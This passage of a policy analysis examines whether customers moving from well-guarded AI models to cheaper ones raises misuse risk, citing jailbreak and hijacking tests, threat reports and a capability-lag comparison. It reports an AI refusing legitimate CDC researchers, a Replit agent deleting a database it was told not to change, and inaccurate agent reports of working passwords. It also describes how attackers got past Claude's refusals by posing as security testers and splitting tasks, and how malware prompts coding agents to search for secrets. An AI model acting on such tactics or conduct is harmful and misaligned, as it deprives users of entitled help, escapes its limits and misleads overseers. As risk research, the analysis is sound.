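A customer that buys directly from DeepSeek or Moonshot might get filters that CAISI's set-up leaves out. Two studies from 2026 tested this by sending requests to the developers' own endpoints.

Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, sent DeepSeek V4 Pro requests about terrorism, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When they asked directly, the model refused every time. They then tried three kinds of attack, which took an attacker between 15 minutes and two and a half hours, and 98% to 100% of the requests succeeded in every subject area. The model kept nearly all of its usual ability while answering. If DeepSeek was running classifiers on its service, they did almost nothing to stop these attacks.

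The other study, Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), compares Chinese models directly with a Claude model. Ubicloud, a cloud company, commissioned the security company Superagent to do the testing. Superagent tested Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 through their developers' services, and Nemotron 3 Ultra, an American open-weight model from Nvidia, through the host Together.ai.

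Superagent first used published benchmarks, whose questions are the same for every model. It then had an AI agent invent new attacks on each model and change its approach when an attack failed. The table's last column adds together the agent's attempts in two categories, harmful requests and jailbreaks.

| Model | Refusal score on fixed tests (out of 100) | Jailbreak resistance on fixed tests (out of 100) | Adaptive attacks that worked |
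|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.5 | 100 | 2 of 24 (8%) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 98.1 | 100 | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 98.0 | 99.5 | 10 of 24 (42%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.4 | 93.5 | 18 of 24 (75%) |

Kimi and Nemotron performed almost the same as Claude on the fixed tests but differed from it under the adaptive attacks. Nemotron's result suggests that this difference is not specific to Chinese developers.

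The adaptive percentages are rough because each model faced only 24 attempts in these categories, and the agent chose different attacks for each model. Superagent also counted an attack as successful if the harmful content appeared only in the model's reasoning, the working notes it produces before its answer. Many products hide these notes from users. A fraudster using such a product would see only the refusal, so the real gap for that product is smaller than the table implies.

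Hijacking results varied more between the two methods. In one of the fixed tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro failed 8 of 10 cases, while Claude failed none. Under adaptive attack, 5 of 12 attempts worked against DeepSeek and 3 of 12 against Claude, too small a difference to mean much with so few attempts. Kimi did worse than either, with 9 of 15 attempts succeeding.

Superagent suspects that Claude's advantage comes mostly from the protections around the model, though it did not test this. If it is right, a host could close much of the gap by adding good filters to an open-weight model. The study shows little sign of such filters, since the only provider-side blocking it mentions in the fixed tests is three prompts that Moonshot's service stopped before they reached Kimi. This leaves very little evidence on hosts, because CAISI used its own servers and Struppek and colleagues used DeepSeek's service.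 CAISI warns that tests through a developer's or a host's service might give different results from its own.

### How well guarded the old provider was

A gap this large also requires the old provider's safeguards to work, which they don't always do. Cisco researchers got past the biological-weapons safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns, with success rates as high as 88%, according to The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*. Safeguards can also stop legitimate users. The same article reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak.

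American agents have also had hijacking vulnerabilities. OpenAI disclosed that CAISI found two in ChatGPT Agent that could have let a sophisticated attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using.

The strength of safeguards varies widely even among the leading American labs. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organization FAR.AI measured the cost of reliably getting four models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It could not do this reliably with Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it spent under $300 each on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 to succeed.

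This matters for a customer like Lindy, because part of the traffic it moved came from Gemini. Google DeepMind is a safety-investing lab, but if the Gemini models Lindy used were as easy to break as 3.1 Pro, a determined misuser gained little from the move to DeepSeek. The same misuser would gain much more from a move away from Claude. The strongest safeguards have also been improving quickly. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models, released six months apart, one of which took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other for some kinds of request.

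CAISI's 2025 reference group contained no Google model, so the 8% figure does not cover customers leaving Gemini. The group did include gpt-oss, an open-weight model, which makes it less one-sided than a set of only closed flagship models. The GLM-5.2 assessment compares American models behind classifiers with a Chinese model that has none. That comparison is fair for a customer that will run GLM-5.2 itself without adding filters, but it may overstate the difference for one that buys from Z.ai or from a careful host.

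CAISI's choice of comparison models matters even more for its cost findings. In the V4 Pro evaluation, it excluded American models that performed much worse or cost much more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. A business moving from Opus would save a very different amount. This does not affect the safeguard results.

The 2025 announcement was also openly political. It quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick calling reliance on foreign AI dangerous and shortsighted, so readers might reasonably suspect a government agency of wanting DeepSeek to look bad. But Struppek and colleagues found even higher success rates on a newer DeepSeek model, and CAISI's own report on GLM-5.2 credits a Chinese developer with real improvement.

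### What the cheaper developers do about safety

In at least one case, Z.ai took more precautions than most open-weight developers. When its next model, GLM-5.3, turned out to be far better than GLM-5.2 at exploiting software flaws, the company published the scores and planned to hold back the weights for about two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this delay with the permanent restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic. The delay gives defenders some time to prepare, but once it ends, anyone can download the model.

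The *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies from 0 to 4 in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. A panel of seven researchers and governance experts gave the grades for the Future of Life Institute, a US think tank that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The top three were Anthropic with 2.66, OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). DeepSeek scored 0.47, an F, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*.

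Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud ranked above DeepSeek and the American company xAI. xAI and France's Mistral also failed. The Future of Life Institute concludes that inadequate safety is a global rather than regional problem. Moonshot, whose Kimi models have taken some of the harder work from American labs, was not among the nine companies ranked.

The grades reflect openness as well as safety. The panel relied on public information and what companies supplied, and NDTV reports that DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey. A company that does careful work in private would score badly. The index also covers much that has no effect on a password thief's request, such as plans for controlling future AI systems, so the gap between Anthropic's grade and DeepSeek's does not measure the difference in how often such requests succeed.

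The better grades do not guarantee that the leading labs will keep their present standards. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most such measures are still voluntary. A leading lab can relax its safeguards even if no customer leaves, which would narrow the gap between it and labs with lower grades.

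### How large the gap is

Switching models makes little difference for someone who types a plainly harmful request and gives up after a refusal. Struppek and colleagues' direct requests to DeepSeek all failed, and in Superagent's fixed tests, Claude's refusal score differed from any other model's by at most 14 points. A reasonable range for the difference is 0 to 15 percentage points.

The gap is much wider for someone who spends an hour or two trying to get around the refusals. It was 38 percentage points for Kimi and 67 for DeepSeek in Superagent's adaptive attacks, and 86 for an older DeepSeek model in CAISI's 2025 test. The guarded models complied about 8% of the time in both studies. Compared with that 8%, Struppek and colleagues' success rates on DeepSeek V4 Pro imply a gap of at least 90 points. The gap for a persistent misuser who leaves a well-guarded model is therefore about 35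 to 90 points. It would probably fall below that range for plainly malicious cyber requests to GLM-5.2, and it might also do so for requests that used to go to Gemini.

Someone who runs a model with its refusals removed starts near the top of that range, even with a plain request. The gap can be even larger for technical tasks that reveal no harmful purpose. GLM-5.2 accepted all of SaferAI's cyber tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused most of them. However, many of the people who send such tasks are defenders.

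For a hosted model, the average increase in the chance that a harmful request succeeds depends on how many misusers persist. If one in five did (an illustrative figure), switching from a well-guarded model would raise that chance by roughly 7 to 30 percentage points.

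## Whether switching changes who can misuse AI

The share of misuse attempts that moves because of a switch depends on how people come to be using a particular model.

People determined to misuse AI know what they want to do and will spend time comparing models to choose one. They could already send requests to a hosted model with weak safeguards, or download one with its refusals removed, before any business switched.

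Opportunistic misusers take whatever model comes with a product they already use. An office worker who decides to forge a reference with the company's email assistant probably doesn't know which model it uses. If the assistant refuses, he may write the letter himself or drop the idea.

Users who intend no harm can still be victims when an outsider turns their AI agent against them or the agent does damage by mistake.

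An opportunist who is refused may look for a more compliant model and from then on behave like a determined misuser. How much a business's choice of model matters depends largely on how often this happens.

### What determined misusers choose

Anthropic describes the best-documented case in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In September 2025, a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a small number of them.

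The operators got past Claude's refusals by claiming to work for a security company that was testing its clients' defenses. They also split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless by itself. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at four to six decision points per campaign. Claude sometimes reported finding passwords that turned out not to work, which slowed the attackers. Anthropic banned the accounts and warned the affected organizations. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic published none of the technical traces they needed to check its report.

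A Chinese state group could have run DeepSeek or Qwen on its own machines, where no American company would have seen what it was doing. It chose Claude, probably because Claude was better at the job. Lindy's later move to DeepSeek could not have affected that choice, and neither could similar moves by many other customers.

Other attackers have chosen open-weight models. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) describes PROMPTSTEAL, malware that the Russian military intelligence group APT28 used against Ukraine. Once on a victim's computer, the program used Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder, hosted on Hugging Face, to write commands for collecting files and system information. The task was easy enough for a small model, so APT28 had little reason to risk using one with stronger safeguards.

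Some attackers use both kinds of model. Amazon's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal who broke into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries with help from at least two commercial AI services. The security blog Cyber and Ramen identified the models as DeepSeek and Claude. Amazon judged that the attacker's own skills were limited and found that he gave up on well-defended networks and looked for easier ones. OpenAI's October 2025 update to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes Chinese-speaking users who asked ChatGPT for help with phishing and malware, and asked how DeepSeek could automate more of their work.

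In all these cases the attackers seem to have chosen a model for its ability, its availability or its safeguards. None of the choices depended on how many businesses used the model. Market share could still have a small indirect effect, since more paying customers mean more hosts, lower prices and better software for running open-weight models, which also benefit criminals.

### Why the reports cannot rank models by misuse

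Anthropic and OpenAI publish many more misuse cases involving their own models than cases involving DeepSeek's. Criminals may prefer Claude and ChatGPT, but the reports would look much the same if they didn't, because Anthropic and OpenAI can examine accounts on their own services but not a copy of Qwen on a criminal's own server.

Google can see more misuse because it also investigates break-ins for clients and runs VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files, so it could study malware that called another company's model. But it finds such malware only when the program reaches a victim and someone collects a sample. A phishing email written by a private copy of DeepSeek usually contains nothing that identifies the model.

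Even AI products sold to criminals as independent can run on models from well-known labs. In February 2026 Google reported that Xanthorox, which its sellers advertised as a custom-built AI for crime, ran on several commercial and third-party models, including Gemini. Xanthorox's operator, a determined misuser, chose those models, and his customers got whichever ones he had connected.

Labs with safeguards occasionally learn what happened after they refused a request. OpenAI's February 2026 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan an online campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. OpenAI was able to conclude that the operation had gone ahead without its help only because the user returned weeks later and asked ChatGPT to edit reports on the work.

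### The right baseline

Whether a switch adds risk depends on what it is compared with. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) propose assessing an open model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond that already posed by closed models and older tools such as web search.

Kapoor and colleagues' framework has six steps. The analyst identifies a specific threat, estimates the risk that exists without open models, and lists the defenses already in place. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models increase the risk, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states the remaining uncertainties. When Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to earlier studies of misuse, they found that most had skipped part of the comparison. The clearest evidence was that open image models had already made it easier to create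 sexual images of people without their consent.

The framework needs a different baseline when applied to Lindy. DeepSeek had published V4-Flash's weights before Lindy adopted the model, so the existing risk already includes anything people determined to misuse the model could do with its weights. Publishing the weights may have added a lot of risk, but Lindy added almost none from people who could already get their own copy when it rented one.

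The steps between writing a phishing email and stealing money also limit how much harm switching can add in ordinary fraud. The email still has to pass a spam filter and persuade its reader, and the bank may still stop the payment. Those defenses work the same way whichever model wrote the email. Losses therefore rise proportionally less than the number of phishing emails a model agrees to write.

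For opportunistic misusers and victims, the baseline is the guarded model that previously ran the product. They would not have downloaded a weaker model themselves, so its availability elsewhere did not expose them to it.

### How often blocked people go elsewhere

Criminologists have studied a similar problem for decades. When better locks or more police make one kind of crime harder, offenders might move to another place, target or method, which is called displacement. Hesseling (1994), in *Displacement*, reviewed 55 studies of this. He found no displacement in 22 of them and some in the other 33, but never enough to cancel the whole benefit.

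In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, Guerette and Bowers (2009) examined 102 evaluations of crime prevention measures. They found displacement in 26% of the observations they could check and the opposite in 27%, where crime also fell in places or categories that the measure had not targeted. Researchers can miss displacement because they don't know where to look for it, so the true share with displacement may be higher.

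A West German road-safety law shows how the result can depend on the offender. In 1980 police began fining motorcyclists on the spot for riding without a helmet. *Motorcycle Theft, Helmet Legislation and Displacement* (Mayhew, Clarke and Elliott, 1989) reports that motorcycle thefts fell by about two thirds over the next six years, while car thefts rose only slightly. Someone who saw an unlocked motorcycle and wanted a ride rarely had a helmet with him, and riding without one now attracted the police, but a professional thief could bring one.

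Moving to another supplier is easier online. In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) found that taking down a single website that sold attacks to knock other sites offline reduced attacks only briefly. A coordinated FBI operation against many of these websites in December 2018 cut attacks by about a third for at least ten weeks. Drug markets on the dark web recovered faster. In *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?*, Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017) found that trade returned to its earlier level within a month or two of a large international raid.

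Chatbots are probably closer to these online markets than to motorcycles. One chatbot works much like another, many are free, and a person can try a second one within a minute. Opportunistic misusers therefore probably switch more often than the average offender in Hesseling's studies. But many of them will still give up after a refusal, because the task, such as forging a reference, was never that important to them.

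Partial displacement is also why a switch can cause harm. Some people who would have given up after a refusal can get help from a model with weaker safeguards. If everyone who was refused found help elsewhere, the guarded model would prevent no misuse, and replacing it with a weaker one would not add any.

### Opportunistic misusers and the model in front of them

Crime studies mostly examine what happens when someone blocks a way to commit a crime. When customers switch labs, an existing way to misuse AI becomes easier instead. The social network X accidentally tested the effect of such a change at the end of 2025, when it made it very easy for users to alter other people's photographs with xAI's Grok. Many users asked Grok to undress women in the pictures, and it often complied.

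The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) that Grok made about three million sexualized images in 11 days. The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images. Open-weight image models and "nudify" websites had offered the same thing for years, but many people who had not been using them evidently made such images with Grok because it was readily available.

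A typical switch would probably have a smaller effect than Grok's case suggests. Grok's users could see and copy each other's requests on X, and the feature attracted worldwide attention. Lindy's customers may not notice that the model has changed. A switch that users don't notice would affect only the harmful requests they were going to make anyway, at least until word spread that the product had become more compliant.

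Scammers also seem to rely on whatever is popular. In *We set out to craft the perfect phishing scam. Major AI chatbots were happy to help.* (2025), people who had been forced to work in scam compounds in Southeast Asia told Reuters that ChatGPT was a routine tool for writing to victims. The compounds' managers are determined criminals who could have set up a private model, but using a familiar chatbot was evidently easier. If their workers switched to a cheaper chatbot because it had become the standard one, its safeguards would apply to their requests instead of ChatGPT's.

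Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 describes a Telegram bot that used models from several companies to help with romance scams. The bot had more than 10,000 monthly users and advertised Claude as the model with high emotional intelligence. A scammer could get past one company's refusals by selecting another model from the bot's menu.

How much a switch affects misuse therefore depends heavily on the product. Lindy's customers pay for help with work email and calendars, and few are likely to be looking for a way to commit fraud. A free, anonymous chatbot will attract many more opportunists. It is therefore more worrying when consumer-facing work on Vercel's gateway moves to another model than when, say, a law firm's document review does. A product maker with strong safeguards of its own could still switch models without making misuse much easier.

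### Victims of hijacked and careless agents

Market share directly affects the risk of hijacking, because the attacker usually doesn't choose which model will read his planted instructions. More people are exposed as more agents come into use, and the chance that an attack works depends on which models run those agents.

Attackers also use agents that victims have already installed. Google's November 2025 report describes QUIETVAULT, malware that steals login credentials from software developers. It also prompts AI coding tools on the infected machine to search for more secrets. The attacker needs no account with an AI company, and the victim pays for the tokens. Whether the search succeeds depends partly on whether the victim's model detects that the request is malicious.

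If weakly guarded models gained market share, the number of attacks could also increase. Planting a hidden instruction on a web page may not be worth the trouble if 2% of the agents that visit would follow it, but it might be if 10% would. Harm to victims could then grow faster than the weaker models' share, since both the number of attacks and their success rate would rise. A market divided among many models would partly offset this, because an instruction that works on DeepSeek may fail on Kimi.

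Agents can also do damage without an attacker. In July 2025 an agent from the coding company Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software investor, although he had told it to make no changes. Accidents like this become more common as people hand more work to agents, even if nobody changes provider. The tests of hijacking and harmful requests described earlier don't measure how often agents cause such accidents, so they don't show whether cheaper models cause more of them. A less capable model might make more mistakes, but its user might also trust it with less.

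### What Anthropic's 5% to 7% estimate covers

Estimating usage-layer harm also requires knowing how many misusers the labs with stronger safeguards have. Anthropic estimated that rule-breaking customers supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue, but that share doesn't show how many misusers it has. Vedomosti's *Покупатели серого доступа к Claude принесли Anthropic до $2,3 млрд* (2026), a Russian business newspaper article about unofficial access to Claude, puts the revenue from these customers at $1.66 billion to $2.33 billion.

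The amended prospectus of 2 November repeats the estimate, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). The estimate counts breaches of usage policies, which prohibit harmful activities such as writing malware, and breaches of commercial terms. Commercial terms also restrict who may buy Claude and what they may do with its answers, so a customer can break them without trying to hurt anyone.

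For example, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* bars organizations that are more than half owned by companies headquartered in places Anthropic does not serve, such as China. The ban applies wherever the organization operates. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore would break the rules by using Claude to fix its payroll software.

Another possible violation is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Adam Levine of Barron's writes in an article carried by Mint that the 5% to 7% probably includes AI labs doing this. Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude* mentions unauthorized resale and use from countries where Claude is unavailable, including Russia. Both explanations are plausible, but neither article gives a breakdown from Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic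 Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that the original filing did not identify the customers. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* found no further detail about distillation revenue in the amendment.

Ordinary criminals are unlikely to account for most of the total because it is so large. If a million fraudsters had each spent $100 a month on Claude for nine months, they would have paid $900 million, about half of the lower estimate, and writing scam emails costs much less than $100 a month. Resellers, companies in excluded regions and developers collecting training data are more likely to account for most of it, because they can all use enormous numbers of tokens.

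Distillation alone could account for the figure only if it had grown far beyond the campaigns Anthropic has reported. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. At a dollar per exchange, which is probably too high for most of them, that would come to about $16 million, or about 1% of the lower estimate. Later campaigns may have been far larger.

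So 5% to 7% is not a good estimate of the share of requests that are harmful. A person who made one very dangerous request might have paid only a few cents. The figure also overstates harmful spending if most of the customers were only in the wrong country or reselling access. But it leaves out misuse that Anthropic has not detected, and EconoTimes notes that the estimate may change as monitoring improves.

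In the same filings, Anthropic warns that users it removes may return through replacement accounts, EconoTimes reports. Vedomosti describes a market of middlemen who constantly look for replacements for blocked accounts. Many of the people Anthropic bans apparently would rather return to Claude than move to a model that would accept them. Claude's ability or convenience seems to matter more to them than the risk of another ban.

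### What disappears from view

Anthropic was able to warn GTG-1002's targets because the group was using Claude. If the group had run an equally capable model on its own servers, the targets would have had to discover the attack themselves. A business that leaves a lab doesn't cause GTG-1002 to switch models, but the lab can no longer monitor that business's users.

A lab sees less of people who use its model through another company's product, so it loses less visibility when a Lindy user leaves than when someone with their own Claude account does. A company that hosts a model can also cut off some misuse. For instance, APT28's malware depended on access keys that Hugging Face could revoke once it knew about them.

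Lost visibility also makes the harm harder to measure. If half of a lab's misusers leave along with its customers, its next threat report may contain about half as many cases, and readers could mistake that for progress. Banks, police and security companies will still see the results of successful crimes, but they will see them later, usually without learning which model helped, and they will see almost none of the failed attempts.

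Labs with stronger safeguards also lose information they could use to improve them. Their investigators learn new tricks from the accounts they catch, such as GTG-1002's claim to be testing a client's defenses. They will keep learning from determined attackers who still want the best model, but they will learn less from the simple scams and hijackings that move to other labs along with ordinary products.

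### An example with invented numbers

Suppose guarded models run 80% of AI products and less-guarded models run the other 20%. Businesses then switch until guarded models run only 40%. The figures in this example are invented to show how the same change in market share can affect the three groups differently.

"Help elsewhere" is the percentage of people who would find help another way, among those the guarded model would stop but the less-guarded one would not. It is zero for victims, because a hijacking that fails on one person's agent does not move to another of that person's agents.

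| | Determined misusers | Opportunistic misusers | Hijacking of victims' agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Success with a guarded model | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| Success with a less-guarded model | 70% | 20% | 6% |
| Help elsewhere | 95% | 40% | 0% |
| Successes before the switch | 676 | 1,280 | 2,000 |
| Successes after the switch | 688 | 1,640 | 4,000 |
| Increase | 12 (2%) | 360 (28%) | 2,000 (100%) |

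For opportunistic misusers, the less-guarded model helps with 15 more of every 100 attempts. Without it, the misusers would have found help elsewhere in six of those 15 cases and given up in the other nine. The switch affects 40% of the market, or 4,000 of the 10,000 attempts, so misusers get help with 360 attempts (9% of 4,000) that they would otherwise have abandoned.

The gap between the models is much wider for determined misusers, 60 percentage points instead of 15, but the switch adds only 12 successes because 95% of these misusers would have found help elsewhere. If that share were 80%, the switch would add 48 successes. For a task that only guarded frontier models can do well, attackers might have no other source of help, but then switching to a weaker model would not help them either.

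The increase for victims depends most on how many agents are in use. If twice as many agents led to twice as many hijacking attempts, successes would rise from 2,000 to 4,000 with no change in market share. If customers also switched, successes would reach 8,000. The sixfold difference in hijacking rates is also only a guess. CAISI found a twelvefold difference for an old DeepSeek model, while Superagent's adaptive tests found less than a twofold difference between DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude.

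The table does not weight successes by how much damage each one does. The switch adds 2,360 successes among opportunists and victims and 12 among determined misusers, a ratio of about 197 to 1. If a determined misuser's success did more than 197 times as much damage as an average success in the other groups, those 12 would account for most of the added harm. The damage from a stolen password and the damage from a shut-down hospital network could easily differ by that much.

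## Whether the shift matters for catastrophic misuse

The invented example has 12 extra successes by determined misusers because it assumes that one in 20 of them would not find help elsewhere. If the figure were one in 1,000, the same switch would add about one success every four years. One in 1,000 is probably closer to the truth for the worst kinds of misuse, because someone who has spent months planning to kill thousands of people is unlikely to stop after one model refuses.

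### Why one available model is enough

Fraud does its damage through many small attempts, but a catastrophic attack could come from a single person or group. They would need only one model that is capable enough and will help them, whether it has 5% of the market or 60%.

Suppose an attack needs an ability that only the best closed models have. A business that switches to a cheaper model then doesn't help an attacker, because the cheaper model can't do the task either. Once someone publishes an open-weight model that can, the attacker can download it or rent it from whichever host screens customers least. A business that switches after that gives the attacker almost no further help.

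With 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is far too large for an ordinary laptop, but a group capable of a catastrophic attack could probably rent suitable machines. Smaller models also catch up. *Open-weight models*, from the research organization Epoch AI, includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year. Researchers at the security company Dream have already traced an automated attack on Taiwan's government to open-source AI agents, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

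David Manheim, who founded a nonprofit concerned with humanity's long-term survival, points out in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that most people have no wish to commit terrorism. The few who do rarely have the expertise to build a biological weapon. The worry is that AI could supply that expertise, in which case the danger depends on whether those few people can get access to a suitable model.

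*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute to such an attack. Decisions by these three groups largely determine whether the weights of dangerous models become public and who can get them. A company that chooses a cheaper email assistant cannot determine either by itself.

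Customers' departure could still matter if it caused a capable, weakly guarded model to exist sooner, or if it put dangerous abilities into products whose users would never have looked for them.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The date depends on the capability lag. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI found the highest-scoring open-weight model and the most recent date on which that model would have roughly matched the best model available. The gap between that date and the day in question averaged four months.

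Epoch's test for whether an open-weight model has caught up with an older model is lenient. Benchmark scores contain statistical error, so Epoch recalculated the index many times from randomly resampled results. It counted the open-weight model as having caught up if that model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the gap grew to six months.

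Even that gap may be an underestimate. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers optimize more for the public ones, and that leading labs don't always release their best models. An analysis on the forum LessWrong, *how far behind are open models*, concludes that the real gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show.

UK AISI measured the lag only on cyber tasks. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, some of which a data analyst with little security knowledge could do and others that require more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. UK AISI also tested models in a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where the full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2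 got as far in this test as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older.

UK AISI therefore puts the cyber lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. It is less confident in the network result because it has fewer such tests. A model can also stall in a long attack because it loses track of its plan, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step.

American government testers reached similar figures. CAISI found GLM-5.2 comparable in cyber ability to Opus 4.6, a model four months older, and in overall ability to GPT-5.2, a model six months older. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, estimated that GLM-5.3, which followed in August, was about four months behind, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Epoch's cyber index puts GLM-5.3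 six to seven months behind.

| Tester | Open-weight model | Abilities | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best available, January–May 2026 | General | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| NIST, via The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

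A developer that concentrates on one dangerous skill may catch up in it sooner than these average lags suggest. Axios reports, for example, that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find software flaws by letting it practice in controlled environments.

### Which danger thresholds models have reached

The lag matters most once a closed model becomes able to do serious harm. Developers mark such points with danger thresholds, levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. In September 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, its first model at that level. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved that level for models that could attack many well-defended systems without human help. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers help with known chemical and biological weapons, and its CB-2 threshold covers help with novel ones that could do more damage. Anthropic judged that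 Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

No published test has shown an open-weight model matching Astra. Outsiders can't easily repeat OpenAI's internal assessment on GLM-5.3, so any comparison has to rely on shared benchmarks.

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI found Moonshot's Kimi K3 well behind the leading closed models. In the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two most reliable closed models. ExploitBench tests whether models can build attacks on 41 known flaws in browser software. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running arbitrary code on the target, while the best closed models did so for 20 flaws on average.

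GLM-5.3 came much closer a month later. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that when Anthropic ran ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Anthropic's own restricted model, Mythos Preview, did so in 56. On another Anthropic benchmark, GLM-5.3 fully succeeded at 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 succeeded at none.

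Anthropic competes with Z.ai and gains if customers think GLM-5.3 is dangerous. But in Z.ai's own tests, only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on ExploitBench, and Z.ai thought the result serious enough to delay releasing the weights. GLM-5.3's near-tie with Mythos Preview doesn't show that it matches the best closed models, because stronger ones have come out since Mythos Preview in April.

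The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks with many dependent stages. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). In a separate assessment, Astra completed nine of ten scenarios. The scenarios were not identical, but the difference is large enough to suggest that GLM-5.3 is well below Astra's level.

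Irregular also found that some of GLM-5.3's apparent skill at spotting flaws may be memory. In a test where models had to find flaws planted in open-source code, code that GLM-5.3 remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Such a model may do worse on private software it has never seen. Irregular had seen closed models rely on memory in the same way, so the finding casts doubt on their scores too and doesn't necessarily change the lag between GLM-5.3 and those models.

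There is much less evidence for biology. CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 did not check whether the model's answers were right. OpenAI's August 2025 paper *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes training the company's open-weight model, gpt-oss, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. This is a sensible way to test an open-weight model, since an attacker could do the same. The retrained model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below High, the level one step under Critical.

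Open-weight models have improved a lot since then. Anthropic introduced its stronger safeguards against biological misuse with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. By April 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored about eight points above Opus 4 on Epoch's index, roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The index measures general ability, not biology specifically. Still, an open-weight model may already have passed the level that worried the labs in 2025, even though no one has demonstrated it.

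### A laboratory trial with novices

How worrying that would be depends on how much AI helps someone trying to do the work. Written tests suggest it could help a lot. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, developed a 322-question test on troubleshooting virology experiments. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, while novices with AI help scored 28% and the latest models on their own scored 55% to 61%.

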